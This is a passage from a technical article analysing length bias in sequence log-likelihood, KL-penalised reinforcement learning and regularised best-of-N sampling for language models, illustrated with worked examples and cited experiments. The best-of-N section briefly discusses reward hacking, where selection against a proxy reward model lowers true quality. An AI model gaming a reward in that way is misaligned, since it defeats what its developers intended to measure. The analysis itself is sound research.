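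The results for database queries at temperature 1.5 are consistent with likelihood length bias being mostly a side effect of bad samples. But cutting a pool in half also leaves less variation in length, which weakens the correlation even if each extra token lowers the likelihood as much as before.

### Why a correlation is not a slope

The effect of limited variation is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the surprise per token varies from output to output but has nothing to do with length. Write c_L for the standard deviation of length divided by its mean, and c_h for the same ratio for surprise per token. Since the sequence log-likelihood is minus the product of length and average surprise per token, its Pearson correlation with length is

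r = −c_L / √(c_L² + c_h² + c_L²c_h²)

With c_h = 0.3, the correlation between length and log-likelihood is −0.90 when lengths vary a lot (c_L = 0.8) and −0.31 when all the answers have roughly the same length (c_L = 0.1). In both cases, an additional token lowers the log-likelihood by the same amount on average. At 0.5 nats per token, an answer that is 100 tokens longer has a log-likelihood about 50 nats lower.

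This probably accounts for part of the gap between the two sets of measurements. Correct solutions to a school maths problem tend to resemble each other in length, while answers to a general instruction can be a sentence or several paragraphs. It also means that the small correlations in the shorter half-pools do not show that extra tokens are free there. (The simple model is unlikely to be the whole explanation for values as low as −0.02, however. Halving c_L from 0.1 to 0.05 would only bring the correlation down to −0.16. Longer answers in those half-pools may also have had more predictable tokens.)

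Equal correlations can also go with very different slopes. If every log-likelihood in the five-answer example were twice as large, both correlation coefficients would stay the same, but the slope of the best-fitting line would go from −0.39 to −0.79 nats per token. Calculating how much a regulariser takes off the score of a longer answer requires the slope, which comes from fitting a line to log-likelihood against length within each prompt. Neither Ichihara and colleagues nor the Gemma researchers report a slope alongside their correlations. The closest substitutes are the entropy figures of Yang and colleagues, which imply about 0.8 nats per token after supervised fine-tuning in one family of models.

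A perfectly calibrated model would also show a negative correlation between length and likelihood, because each long answer is rarer than a typical short one, so the correlation is not evidence of miscalibration.

### Average log-likelihood can reverse the sign

Dividing each sequence log-likelihood by the number of tokens gives a different picture of the same five answers.

| Answer | Tokens | Sequence log-likelihood | Average log-likelihood |
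|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | −9 | −0.75 |
| B | 30 | −14 | −0.47 |
| C | 55 | −31 | −0.56 |
| D | 90 | −27 | −0.30 |
| E | 160 | −70 | −0.44 |

The Spearman correlation with answer length is −0.9 for the sequence log-likelihood and +0.8 for the average log-likelihood per token. The shortest answer has the highest sequence log-likelihood and the lowest per-token average.

These values are invented, but there is reason to expect something similar in real outputs. Yang and colleagues found that tokens usually become easier to predict over the course of an answer, so a longer answer has a greater share of easy tokens, which raises its average.

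Suppose each of the first m tokens costs a nats, and each later token costs a smaller amount b. An answer of length L, with L at least m, then has

sequence log-likelihood = −(bL + (a − b)m)

average log-likelihood = −(b + (a − b)m/L)

The total falls by b nats with each additional token, while the average rises towards −b. With m = 20, a = 1.0 and b = 0.4, a 20-token answer has a total of −20 and an average of −1.0, and a 200-token answer has a total of −92 and an average of −0.46. For the same model and texts, summing the log-probabilities therefore favours the short answer by 72 nats, while averaging them favours the long one.

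The reversal occurs only if the longer answers are about as sensible as the shorter ones. In the Gemma pools at temperature 1.5, nearly all the longest outputs were failed queries, and their average log-likelihood may well have been low too. It is therefore better to calculate the correlation for the average than to guess its sign from the correlation for the total.

*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) gives an example of the two measures diverging. It compares ways of generating text, including beam search with scores adjusted for length. Although beam search is meant to find highly probable outputs, its outputs here consistently had lower sequence probabilities than those sampled at a low temperature. Zenn and Geiping suggest that the length adjustment may be responsible.

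### Is likelihood a sign of quality?

A bias towards short outputs would matter less if likelihood tracked quality well, because a regulariser that favoured probable outputs would then favour good ones. Likelihood tracks quality only up to a point. A fluent sentence is more probable than the same words jumbled, but the most probable outputs are often poor. This has been called the "likelihood trap" since 2020, and the empty translations that exact search finds are an extreme case.

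Zenn and Geiping studied how the sequence probability of a response relates to its correctness in models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. They used six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, medicine, general knowledge, programming and instruction following, and found that the relation depended on what they compared.

Across prompts in the same benchmark, more probable responses were often more likely to be correct. The relation was strongest on MATH500, a set of competition-style maths problems. It was positive almost everywhere for models with training beyond the base stage. It varied more for base models and was consistently negative for them on IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions. The relation also tended to be stronger where a model was more accurate.

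These results are less impressive than they may seem, for two reasons. For many of the comparisons, Zenn and Geiping sorted responses into ten equal groups by log-probability and correlated the group averages. Averaging removes most of the scatter, so the coefficient can be close to 1 even when log-probability poorly predicts whether a particular response is right. Length may also contribute, because hard problems tend to need long solutions, which have low sequence probabilities. Likelihood could therefore predict correctness across prompts simply by separating easy problems from hard ones.

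Among responses to the same prompt, the relation between probability and correctness mostly vanished. Zenn and Geiping drew 32 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.25 and calculated the rank correlation between the two. The correlations were spread evenly around zero on five of the six benchmarks and had a positive average only on MATH500. They tended to be more positive for prompts that the model usually answered correctly, but overlapped heavily with those for other prompts.

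They also tested whether likelihood could improve majority voting, a common way to raise accuracy by sampling several responses and choosing the most frequent final answer. Giving more probable responses more weight in the vote mostly made the results worse for responses sampled at a low temperature, though it should have helped if those responses were more reliable. Changing the settings of a generation method to produce more probable text did not reliably help either. In the Qwen3 models, such changes lowered accuracy about as often as they raised it.

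The Gemma measurements seem to contradict this. For database queries at temperature 1.5, a randomly chosen correct query had a higher log-likelihood than a randomly chosen incorrect one for the same prompt 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the shorter half of each pool, the figure was still 75%. This is probably because the pools contained different kinds of mistakes. At temperature 1.5, many outputs are broken, and a language model gives broken text a low probability. At temperature 0.25, nearly every response is fluent, and the wrong ones contain plausible errors that the model's probabilities do not distinguish from correct responses.

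Shorter answers were not generally better in the Gemma pools either. On the maths problems, 64% of the shortest fifth of solutions were correct, compared with 71% or 72% of each of the middle three fifths and 63% of the longest fifth. For database queries at temperature 1.0, the shortest fifth were correct least often, at 31%, compared with 43% of the middle fifth. A preference for short answers would have helped only at temperature 1.5, where it would have removed the long failures.

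Ichihara and colleagues' comparison with gold reward is closer to preference optimisation, because it uses open-ended answers and scores them instead of marking them right or wrong. The correlations between probability and reward (−0.224, 0.088 and −0.097) are all weak, and two of the three are negative. Even on AlpacaFarm, which has the strongest correlation, probability accounts for only about 5% of the variation in reward (the square of the coefficient).

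The negative correlation between likelihood and reward on AlpacaFarm (−0.224) may reflect length rather than answer quality, because reward models often give longer outputs higher scores (verbosity bias). If likelihood were related to reward only through length, their correlation would equal the correlation between likelihood and length multiplied by that between length and reward. The first of these is −0.877 on AlpacaFarm, so a correlation of just 0.26 between length and reward would give about −0.23, close to the observed value. Ichihara and colleagues did not include the correlation between length and reward in this comparison, so we cannot tell from their figures whether the reward model gives lower scores to answers because they are probable or because they are short.

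## Does a KL penalty by itself favour short answers?

A KL penalty by itself adds no length preference beyond the reference model's own, provided that the policy can spread its probability over as many outputs as the reference model does. As the policy loses that variety, the penalty starts to favour short answers, because the KL divergence contains the reference model's log-likelihood of each output, which falls steeply with length. This preference is strongest when the policy has to settle on a single output.

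### Two terms that cancel

Splitting the logarithm in the definition of the divergence gives two terms, an identity that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a lemma:

KL(π || π_ref) = −H(π) − E[log π_ref(y | x)], with y drawn from π

H(π) is the policy's entropy, the average of −log π(y | x) over its own outputs. It is high when the policy spreads its probability over many outputs and zero when it always produces the same one. The rest of the formula, −E[log π_ref(y | x)], is the cross-entropy. It measures how improbable the policy's outputs are, on average, under the reference model.

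The cross-entropy includes the likelihood's length bias, so it is much higher for a policy that produces long answers. But there are also far more possible long answers, so the policy's entropy can be much higher too, and the KL penalty subtracts this entropy from the cross-entropy.

In the earlier example, the reference model answers in 20 tokens half the time and in 200 tokens the other half, at 0.5 nats per token. A policy that always answers in 20 tokens, with the reference model's distribution over answers of that length, has a cross-entropy of 10.69 nats (10 for the text and 0.69 for the choice of length) and an entropy of 10, so its KL divergence is 0.69. A policy that does the same at 200 tokens has a cross-entropy of 100.69 and an entropy of 100, so its KL divergence is also 0.69. The penalty is the same for both, although a typical long answer is e^90 times less probable under the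 reference model than a typical short one. If the policy also keeps the reference model's mixture of lengths, its entropy and cross-entropy are equal and the divergence is zero.

### What the best policy looks like

The same cancellation shows up in the exact solution of the penalised objective, π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x). To see why this policy is the best one, substitute DPO's expression for R in terms of π* into the objective. The π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

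E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref) = −β KL(π || π*) + β log Z(x)

*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the objective is highest exactly when π = π*, because training cannot change log Z(x) and a KL divergence is never below zero. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same solution by calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this solution as an application of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(R/β) as the evidence.

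Suppose every output gets the same reward. Then exp(R/β) is the same for all of them, Z(x) equals that value, and the two cancel. The best policy is therefore the reference model, with its length distribution unchanged, for any value of β.

When rewards differ, adding up the solution over all outputs of length L shows what happens to length:

P*(L | x) = P_ref(L | x) · A(L) / Z(x)

Here A(L) is the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's outputs of length L. The formula does not contain the log-likelihoods of individual outputs, so only rewards can shift the penalised optimum towards short or long answers.

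Equal average rewards are not quite enough to leave the lengths alone, however, because the exponential gives extra weight to high values. Suppose short answers always get a reward of 0.5, while half the long ones get 0.3 and half get 0.7. With β = 0.1, A is about 148 for short answers and 558 for long ones. A reference model that writes equal numbers of each would turn into a policy that writes long answers 79% of the time. (The numbers are invented, and the effect would favour short answers if their rewards were the more variable ones.)

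### One short answer and 900 long ones

Suppose the reference model gives one short answer a probability of 0.10 and each of 900 long answers a probability of 0.001, so it answers briefly 10% of the time. If all 901 answers get the same reward, the optimal policy under the KL penalty also answers briefly 10% of the time.

If the policy must instead always give the same answer, its entropy is zero and the KL divergence reduces to −log π_ref(y | x), the surprisal of that answer under the reference model. This is 2.30 nats for the short answer and 6.91 for any of the long ones. When rewards are equal, the penalty therefore favours the short answer, even though the reference model gives a long one nine times out of ten.

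Between these extremes, the penalty on long answers depends on how many of them the policy uses.

| Policy | Cross-entropy | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference model | 6.45 | 6.45 | 0 |
| All 900 long answers, equally often | 6.91 | 6.80 | 0.11 |
| 100 long answers, equally often | 6.91 | 4.61 | 2.30 |
| 10 long answers, equally often | 6.91 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| One long answer | 6.91 | 0 | 6.91 |
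| The short answer | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |

A policy that never gives the short answer but uses all the long ones has a divergence of 0.11 nats, compared with 2.30 for a policy that always gives the short answer. A policy that uses only 100 of the long answers also has a divergence of 2.30, and one that uses fewer is penalised more than always giving the short answer.

When a policy has to choose one output, a long answer is chosen despite its larger penalty if its reward exceeds the short answer's by more than β × (6.91 − 2.30), or 0.46 when β = 0.1. The same applies when a method picks one of N candidates and scores each by its log-likelihood under the reference model, because the score has no entropy term to offset the length bias of the log-likelihood.

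The share of long answers can also fall for reasons other than lost entropy. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among outputs with equal reward. Suppose a checker accepts the short answer and 90 of the 900 long ones, and β is small enough that the policy almost never gives a rejected answer. Under the reference model, the short answer has probability 0.10 and the 90 accepted long ones have a combined probability of 0.09, so the policy gives the short answer 53% of the time instead of 10%. The short answer gains because the checker rejects most of the long ones, while the penalty remains neutral.

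### How much entropy does training remove?

Korbak and colleagues point out that without a penalty, the policy that maximises reward always produces the single highest-scoring output (or a few, if they tie), even if the reward perfectly captures what people want. They cite loss of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation as signs of this collapse.

The KL penalty prevents complete collapse, at least in theory. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the optimal policy under the penalty gives nonzero probability to every output the reference model could produce, but that probability can be very small. With β = 0.04, a reward advantage of one multiplies the odds between two outputs by e^25, or about 70 billion. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward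 pushes the policy towards collapse and the KL penalty only opposes that pressure, so developers must tune β carefully. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, which removes the pressure and leaves the KL term to keep the policy near the reference model.

In practice, training ends somewhere between full variety and a single output. Suppose the policy's outputs have a cross-entropy of 0.5 nats per token. Subtracting the policy's entropy per token gives the KL divergence per token, k. The last column of the table compares two policies with the same k, one that writes 200 tokens and one that writes 20. It leaves out the small part of the divergence that comes from the choice of length.

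| Policy's entropy per token | k, in nats per token | Extra divergence of the 200-token policy, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 45 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 90 |

The penalty includes none of the 90-nat likelihood length bias in the top row and all of it in the bottom row, where the policy has no entropy left. For simplicity, the table holds the cross-entropy fixed. A policy usually loses entropy by choosing likely tokens more often, which also lowers the cross-entropy, so the true k would tend to be smaller than the fall in entropy.

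### Adding up the penalty over tokens

Training software computes the penalty token by token. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) sets out the chain rule behind this. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole outputs equals the expected sum of the divergences between their next-token distributions at each position in outputs sampled from the policy. The rule is exact even when outputs differ in length, because the end-of-sequence token counts as one of the tokens.

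A policy that differs from the reference model by k nats at every token has a total divergence of kL for an output of L tokens. With k = 0.05 and β = 0.04, the penalty is 0.04 for a 20-token answer and 0.40 for a 200-token answer. That difference matters if rewards run from 0 to 1. Both penalties are a tenth of what the raw log-likelihood would give at 0.5 nats per token. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves a general version of this result for the reasoning that models write before an answer. If the policy departs from the reference model by at least some fixed amount at a constant fraction of the tokens, the summed penalty grows at least in proportion to length.

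At first sight this contradicts the neutral optimum, but at the optimum k is not constant. Rearranging the formula for π* gives

R(x, y) − β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = β log Z(x)

The right-hand side is the same for every output to a given prompt. Once the policy is optimal, reward minus penalty is therefore equal for long and short answers, so further training favours neither. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.04, the log-ratio of any output is between −25 and 25 nats, whatever its length. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, that is at most 0.025 nats per token on average in either direction. The optimal policy differs from the reference model only where the difference affects the reward.

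A policy still in training may be far from this. One set of weights produces every token, so a change that raises the reward, such as a more formal tone, can alter the probabilities throughout a text. Each extra sentence in that tone then adds to the penalty without adding to the reward. Training can reduce the penalty by undoing the unnecessary changes or by making the answers shorter. In the second case the penalty would favour short answers, but this effect would come from the unnecessary changes and should fade as training removes them.

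*Distill Where the Student Goes* avoids the sum. It trains a small model for question answering and holds it near a larger teacher model, which takes the place of the usual reference model. The penalty is the average divergence per token. A short lemma compares the two forms:

summed penalty = L × mean penalty

With a fixed β, summing is therefore equivalent to applying the mean penalty with strength βL. At β = 0.1, the effective strength is 2 for a 20-token answer and 20 for a 200-token one. According to the paper, a summed penalty can favour shorter outputs for this reason, and its strength is harder to tune across datasets.

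The lemma is correct, but the warning applies only when the divergence per token stays about the same as answers get longer. Consider a policy that differs from the reference model by 0.5 nats at each of the first 20 tokens and agrees with it afterwards. Before multiplying by β, the summed penalty is 10 nats whether the answer stops at 20 tokens or continues to 200. The mean penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.05 nats per token, because the extra 180 tokens add no divergence. In this case the summed penalty is neutral about length and the mean penalty favours long answers.

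With a constant reward, the summed and mean KL penalties are both zero when the policy equals the reference model, so neither would change the length of the policy's answers. With other rewards, the formula for π* holds only for the sum. *Distill Where the Student Goes* acknowledges this and treats the formula as intuition for its method. The paper also adds a bounded length penalty to the reward to discourage runaway outputs, which a mean KL term does little to prevent.

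### Reward or loss?

Whether the summed penalty affects length depends on where developers put it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that the gradient of the KL divergence, which determines how training adjusts the model to reduce the divergence, has two parts. One part adjusts the next-token probabilities at each position. The other makes a whole output less probable in proportion to its total penalty, and this is the part that could discourage long outputs, because their penalties add up.

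In the classical method, developers subtract the penalty from the reward, which keeps the part of the penalty's gradient that acts on whole outputs. For the plain log-ratio, the other part is zero on average, so leaving it out does not change the average gradient. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each output's reward with the average for a group of outputs to the same prompt. It popularised adding the penalty directly to the training loss, which removes the part of the gradient that acts on whole outputs. GRPO usually estimates the divergence at each token as r − 1 − log r, where r is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. On average, the remaining gradient pulls each next-token distribution, including the probability of stopping, towards the reference model's. It does not penalise an output for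 its total length, so the kL argument applies much less directly to GRPO than to the classical method.

Shah and colleagues tested the combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems. Training was stable with the plain log-ratio in the reward. In the loss, the log-ratio's average gradient is zero, so it does not restrain the policy, and some of those runs became unstable. The estimator that GRPO uses led to collapse in the reward but was stable in the loss, although its gradient there is not that of the intended divergence. An experiment could therefore find that β has no effect on length simply because the plain log-ratio was in the loss instead of the reward.

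### Experiments that vary β

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) provide the most detailed comparison of lengths in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained models based on LLaMA-7B with PPO on three tasks: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions from StackExchange) and RLCD (conversations with machine-generated preferences). They used a β of 0.04 as standard and 0.12 as a stronger setting, and went no higher because larger values kept the training from converging. In a separate experiment, they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards only closeness to a target length, and trained with and without the KL penalty. The table gives average output lengths in tokens.

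| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Reward model, β = 0.04 | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Reward model, β = 0.12 | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Length formula, β = 0.04 | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Length formula, β = 0 | 167 | 248 | 163 |
| Target length in the formula | 156 | 250 | 120 |

The reward models favoured long answers, with an average correlation between length and reward of 0.55 to 0.72 among answers to the same prompt, and training made the outputs longer on every task. Tripling β removed most of the increase on WebGPT, very little of it on Stack and none on RLCD. The answers on Stack were already close to the length limit, which left less room for an effect. The stronger penalty also lowered rewards on all three tasks, and a simulated panel of judges preferred the standard model's answers more often than not.

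With the length formula, outputs on WebGPT and RLCD stayed well below the target when the KL penalty was used and overshot it otherwise. Judges also preferred answers from the policy trained with the penalty. On RLCD, these beat the fine-tuned model's answers in 64% of comparisons, against 51% for answers from the policy trained without it. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive padding, to which the reference model would assign low probability, and so makes the policy reach the target with more descriptive text.

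*MT-R1-Zero* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a model that reasons before it translates. Without a KL penalty, its responses first became shorter, then fluctuated and grew longer. The researchers conclude that the penalty limits response length but not quality gains, most of which came before the responses had grown much.

These results could mean that the penalty favours short outputs in general, or that it pulls length back towards the reference model's. Either effect would shorten outputs here, because the reference models wrote less than the trained policies. In the table of Singhal and colleagues' runs, no average length is below that of the fine-tuned model. A pull towards the reference would produce this pattern, but so could a weak preference for short outputs.

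The training algorithm can also change response length by itself. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes one such effect to PPO averaging the loss over all the tokens in a response. Under common settings, this favours shorter responses when the reward is positive and longer ones when it is negative, because a longer response spreads the negative reward over more tokens. A stronger KL penalty lowers the total reward and might make it negative, so differences in length between PPO runs with different values of β may partly reflect this effect.

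A better test uses a reward that favours *short* outputs. A KL penalty that favoured brevity would then speed up the shortening, while a pull towards the reference model would slow it down. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, though its aim was to test whether pressure to be brief makes a model's language less like that of humans.

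They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Most sentences had two correct versions that differed by one token, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". The reward was 1 for a correct, properly formatted sentence, minus a length penalty for each token. They tested four length penalties (0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1), each with β = 0 and β = 0.04 and with three random seeds, making 24 runs in total. They divided the summed loss by a constant instead of by each output's length, which avoids the averaging effect found in PPO.

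Clark and colleagues use the formula for π* to predict the result. If the versions differ by Δ tokens and the length penalty is λ per token, then

log[π*(short) / π*(long)] = log[π_ref(short) / π_ref(long)] + λΔ/β

The reference model's odds appear on the right-hand side of the formula without a multiplier, so the KL penalty preserves whatever preference the reference model has for the shorter version and does not strengthen it. Any further shift comes from λ, and a larger β reduces it. If the reference model gives the two versions even odds, their lengths differ by one token and β = 0.04, the formula predicts that the policy will choose the shorter version 56% of the time at λ = 0.01, 68% at λ = 0.03 and 92% at λ = 0.1.

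Without the KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the models use the short version over 98% of the time in both trained constructions with an optional "that". With the KL penalty, use of the short version rose more gradually as λ increased. With neither penalty, both versions earned the same reward and nothing kept the policy near its original mix of the two versions, so the models ended up using the short version anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the random seed.

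The KL penalty therefore worked against the shortening, as expected if it pulls the model towards the reference model rather than favouring short answers. It also limited how far the shortening spread to other constructions. Models trained with and without the penalty began to drop "that" in related constructions absent from the training data. Among four less closely related constructions, only one shifted towards its shorter version, and only without the penalty.

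The evidence is narrow because it comes from one small model, single sentences and length differences of about one token. The implementation also placed the KL penalty in the loss, where its gradient is not exactly the one the formula assumes. Over hundreds of tokens, the policy has many more chances to drift from the reference model in ways that increase the penalty without raising the reward. This might create pressure towards shorter answers, which this experiment could not detect.

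## What happens when best-of-N is penalised by reference likelihood?

Best-of-N returns a single output, so a KL penalty in its score reduces to a penalty on each candidate's improbability under the reference model. This penalises long candidates far more than short ones, because longer text tends to have lower likelihood and no entropy term offsets that bias. In the fullest published comparison, the penalty never improved on plain best-of-N and often led to much worse choices.

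### A charge for every token

The penalty was meant to cure over-optimisation. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling to Mitigate Reward Hacking for Language Model Alignment*, trained small proxy reward models on 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons and found that the gold reward of the selected outputs rose with N up to a point and then fell. A smaller N avoids the decline but gives up part of the gain. They therefore kept N large and borrowed the closeness term from training:

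score(y) = R(x, y) − β KL(π_y || π_ref)

Here π_y is the policy that always outputs y. Its entropy is zero, so the divergence is the surprisal −log π_ref(y | x). The rule therefore picks the candidate with the highest R(x, y) + β log π_ref(y | x). For an output of L tokens with an average surprisal of h nats per token, this score is R(x, y) − βhL.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the log-likelihoods of two candidates differ by 300 nats, which at 0.5 nats per token is a length difference of 600 tokens. The table gives the reward advantage the longer candidate needs to be selected.

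| β | Reward advantage needed |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 30 |

At β = 0.0001, the penalty changes the choice only when the candidates' rewards are close. Above about 0.0033, the longer candidate loses even if its reward is 1 and the shorter one's is 0. Values common in training, such as 0.04 or 0.1, would make the reward almost irrelevant here. As β goes to infinity, the rule selects the most probable of the N candidates, which is usually one of the shortest.

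The term also overstates how far best-of-N departs from the reference model. Best-of-N does not always output y, because another run would draw different candidates. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that the conventional formula for this distance, which gives 3.86 nats for N = 128, is an upper bound on the true divergence. A similar limit holds for any rule that picks one of N samples. An output must be drawn before it can be selected, and the chance of drawing it is at most N times its probability under the distribution that supplies the candidates. The log-ratio relative to that distribution therefore never exceeds log N, or 4.85 nats for N = 128, whatever the output's length. The penalty on a single output, by comparison, can be hundreds of nats.

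### Results with the deterministic rule

Jinnai and colleagues tested the rule on the 805 evaluation instructions of AlpacaFarm, using 128 responses per instruction from Mistral 7B SFT β. They chose responses with one reward model and scored the chosen ones with another. With the best β, the rule beat plain best-of-N when the two reward models agreed only weakly, but the result was sensitive to β. In the final version of the paper, published in April 2025, the rule appears only in an appendix, where they call its improvement over best-of-N marginal.

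For one example prompt, the paper gives KL values from 627 to 5,870 nats, which are hard to reconcile with its limit of 256 new tokens. Even for full-length outputs, these values imply between 2.4 and 23 nats per token. A model that chose uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Mistral's, would average only 10.4. Counting a 256-token prompt as part of the text would still leave 11.5 nats per token at the top of the range. At 0.85 nats per token, the rate inferred earlier for one fine-tuned model, a full-length answer would have a surprisal of about 218 nats. Unless the example used a much higher length limit, something in the scoring seems to have inflated the values. The example is therefore poor evidence for the usual size of the penalty, although the formula alone shows that the rule depends on length.

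Ichihara and colleagues ran the broader test, using five proxy reward models and the same three datasets on which they measured the length correlations of −0.854 to −0.924. For each pair of reward model and dataset, they tuned β on 1,000 training prompts, searching a grid from 0.0001 to 20, and compared the method's outputs with those of plain best-of-N. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which the gold reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored the method's output higher, with ties counting as half. The table gives the results on AlpacaFarm. Its middle column is for a randomised version of the rule, discussed below.

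| Proxy reward model | KL-penalised best-of-N | Stochastic version | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 47.7 | 12.6 | 20.5 |
| SHP-Large | 26.4 | 20.9 | 30.3 |
| SHP-XL | 26.2 | 18.7 | 29.4 |
| PairRM | 50.0 | 28.0 | 27.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 48.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

Tuning the deterministic rule selected β = 0.0001, the lowest value in the grid, for every proxy on every dataset. At β = 0 the rule is plain best-of-N, whose win rate against itself is 50% by definition, so tuning was pushing the penalty towards zero. A smaller β might bring a slight gain, but at 0.00001 a gap of 300 nats in log-likelihood offsets a reward difference of only 0.003, so the penalty would do little except break near-ties.

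The win rates near 50% don't show that the penalty helped either. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is at most 1.8 points, so 47.7 and 48.6 are hard to distinguish from no effect. PairRM's win rate is 50.0 on all three datasets, which suggests that the penalty almost never changed the selection. PairRM's scores probably cover a wide range, since Ichihara and colleagues later raised β to as much as 5,000 when studying another penalty with PairRM.

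The SHP results are much worse. With the penalty, both SHP models had a lower win rate than random sampling on all three datasets. On Helpfulness, SHP-XL fell to 13.9%, compared with 15.1% for random sampling. The two SHP models score an answer with a probability, so their rewards lie between 0 and 1, where a given β has the most effect. But a penalty of 0.03 per 300 nats seems too small to undo all the benefit of choosing among 128 candidates.

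One possible explanation is that the SHP scores of competing candidates differ by only a few hundredths. Another is that the log-likelihoods were as spread out as in Jinnai and colleagues' example, where the gap between 627 and 5,870 would add 0.52 to the difference in penalty at β = 0.0001, about half the range of the reward. The two papers share authors, a language model and sampling settings, so they may also share scoring code, though this is a guess. If they do, the experiments used a stronger penalty than the nominal β implies, and the exact losses would not carry over to an implementation with ordinary log-likelihoods.

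### A randomised rule and its puzzle

Ichihara and colleagues also introduced a stochastic version, which does not commit to one candidate. It looks for the *distribution* over outputs that maximises the standard penalised objective, and then samples from it. The attraction is a guarantee of robustness. They apply an earlier theorem showing that the best policy under this objective is also the best policy against an adversary who lowers the rewards by amounts ΔR, subject to

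Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(ΔR(x, y) / β) ≤ 1

In other words, the policy does as well as possible if the reward model's errors stay within this limit.

The constraint itself also depends on length. No term in the sum can exceed one, so ΔR(x, y) can be at most −β log π_ref(y | x). With β = 0.1 and 0.5 nats per token, the adversary can take up to 1 unit of reward from a 20-token answer and up to 10 from a 200-token answer. The deterministic rule subtracts this maximum from every candidate's reward, as if the reward model might be overrating each answer in proportion to the answer's surprisal. Reward models do make mistakes about long answers, but there is little reason to expect the possible error to be 10 times as large for an answer 10 times as long. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether their reward models' errors satisfy the constraint.

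In the experiments, the stochastic version had a lower win rate than random sampling in 10 of the 15 combinations of proxy and dataset. It averaged 19.3%, compared with 23.8% for random sampling and 40.7% for the deterministic rule.

Part of the trouble may be that reference likelihood is counted twice. The solution of the objective is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β), which would be the right weight for each output if we could list every possible one. But the candidates are sampled from the reference model, so probable outputs already appear more often among them. Multiplying by π_ref again makes the chance of selecting an output roughly proportional to the square of its reference probability.

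In the earlier example with one short answer (probability 0.10) and 900 long ones (0.001 each), about 10 of 100 samples will be the short answer and 90 will be long ones. If all rewards are equal, a uniform choice among the samples gives the short answer 10% of the time, as it should. If each sample is instead weighted by its reference probability, the short answer has a total weight of 10 × 0.10 = 1 and the long ones 90 × 0.001 = 0.09, so the short answer is chosen 92% of the time. Removing duplicates from the pool first would reduce this to about 54%, which is still far too high. With real texts, where a short answer can be e^90 times as probable as a long one, the second factor of π_ref would determine nearly every choice unless the reward term were of comparable size.

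*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* avoids the problem. Its method draws n outputs from the reference model and selects output i with probability

exp(r_i / λ) / Σ exp(r_j / λ)

where r_i is the output's reward and λ has the role of β. The reference model's probabilities enter once, through the sampling. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes best-of-N, and as λ grows it becomes plain sampling from the reference model. The paper proves that for a fixed λ the selected output's distribution approaches the exact solution of the penalised objective as n increases. For rewards between 0 and 1, the remaining divergence is at most sinh²(1/2λ)/n, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. With n = 128 and λ = 0.5, the bound is 0.011 nats, but with λ = 0.1 it is 43 nats, which guarantees nothing. The limit on the usable range of λ comes from having too few samples to find rare high-reward outputs,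 and the bound does not mention length.

The paper proves theorems and works through small numerical examples, so it does not show how the method would have scored on AlpacaFarm. A correct implementation should nevertheless range from random sampling at large λ to best-of-N at small λ. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) bears on whether this flexibility is needed, because it re-examines recent theoretical claims that plain best-of-N is statistically suboptimal and vulnerable to reward hacking.

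Double counting could explain why the stochastic version did worse than random sampling at a large β, where the reward hardly matters and the extra factor of π_ref favours short answers. It cannot explain the poor results at a small β. With the double-counted weights, the chance of selecting a candidate is proportional to

exp( [R(x, y) + β log π_ref(y | x)] / β )

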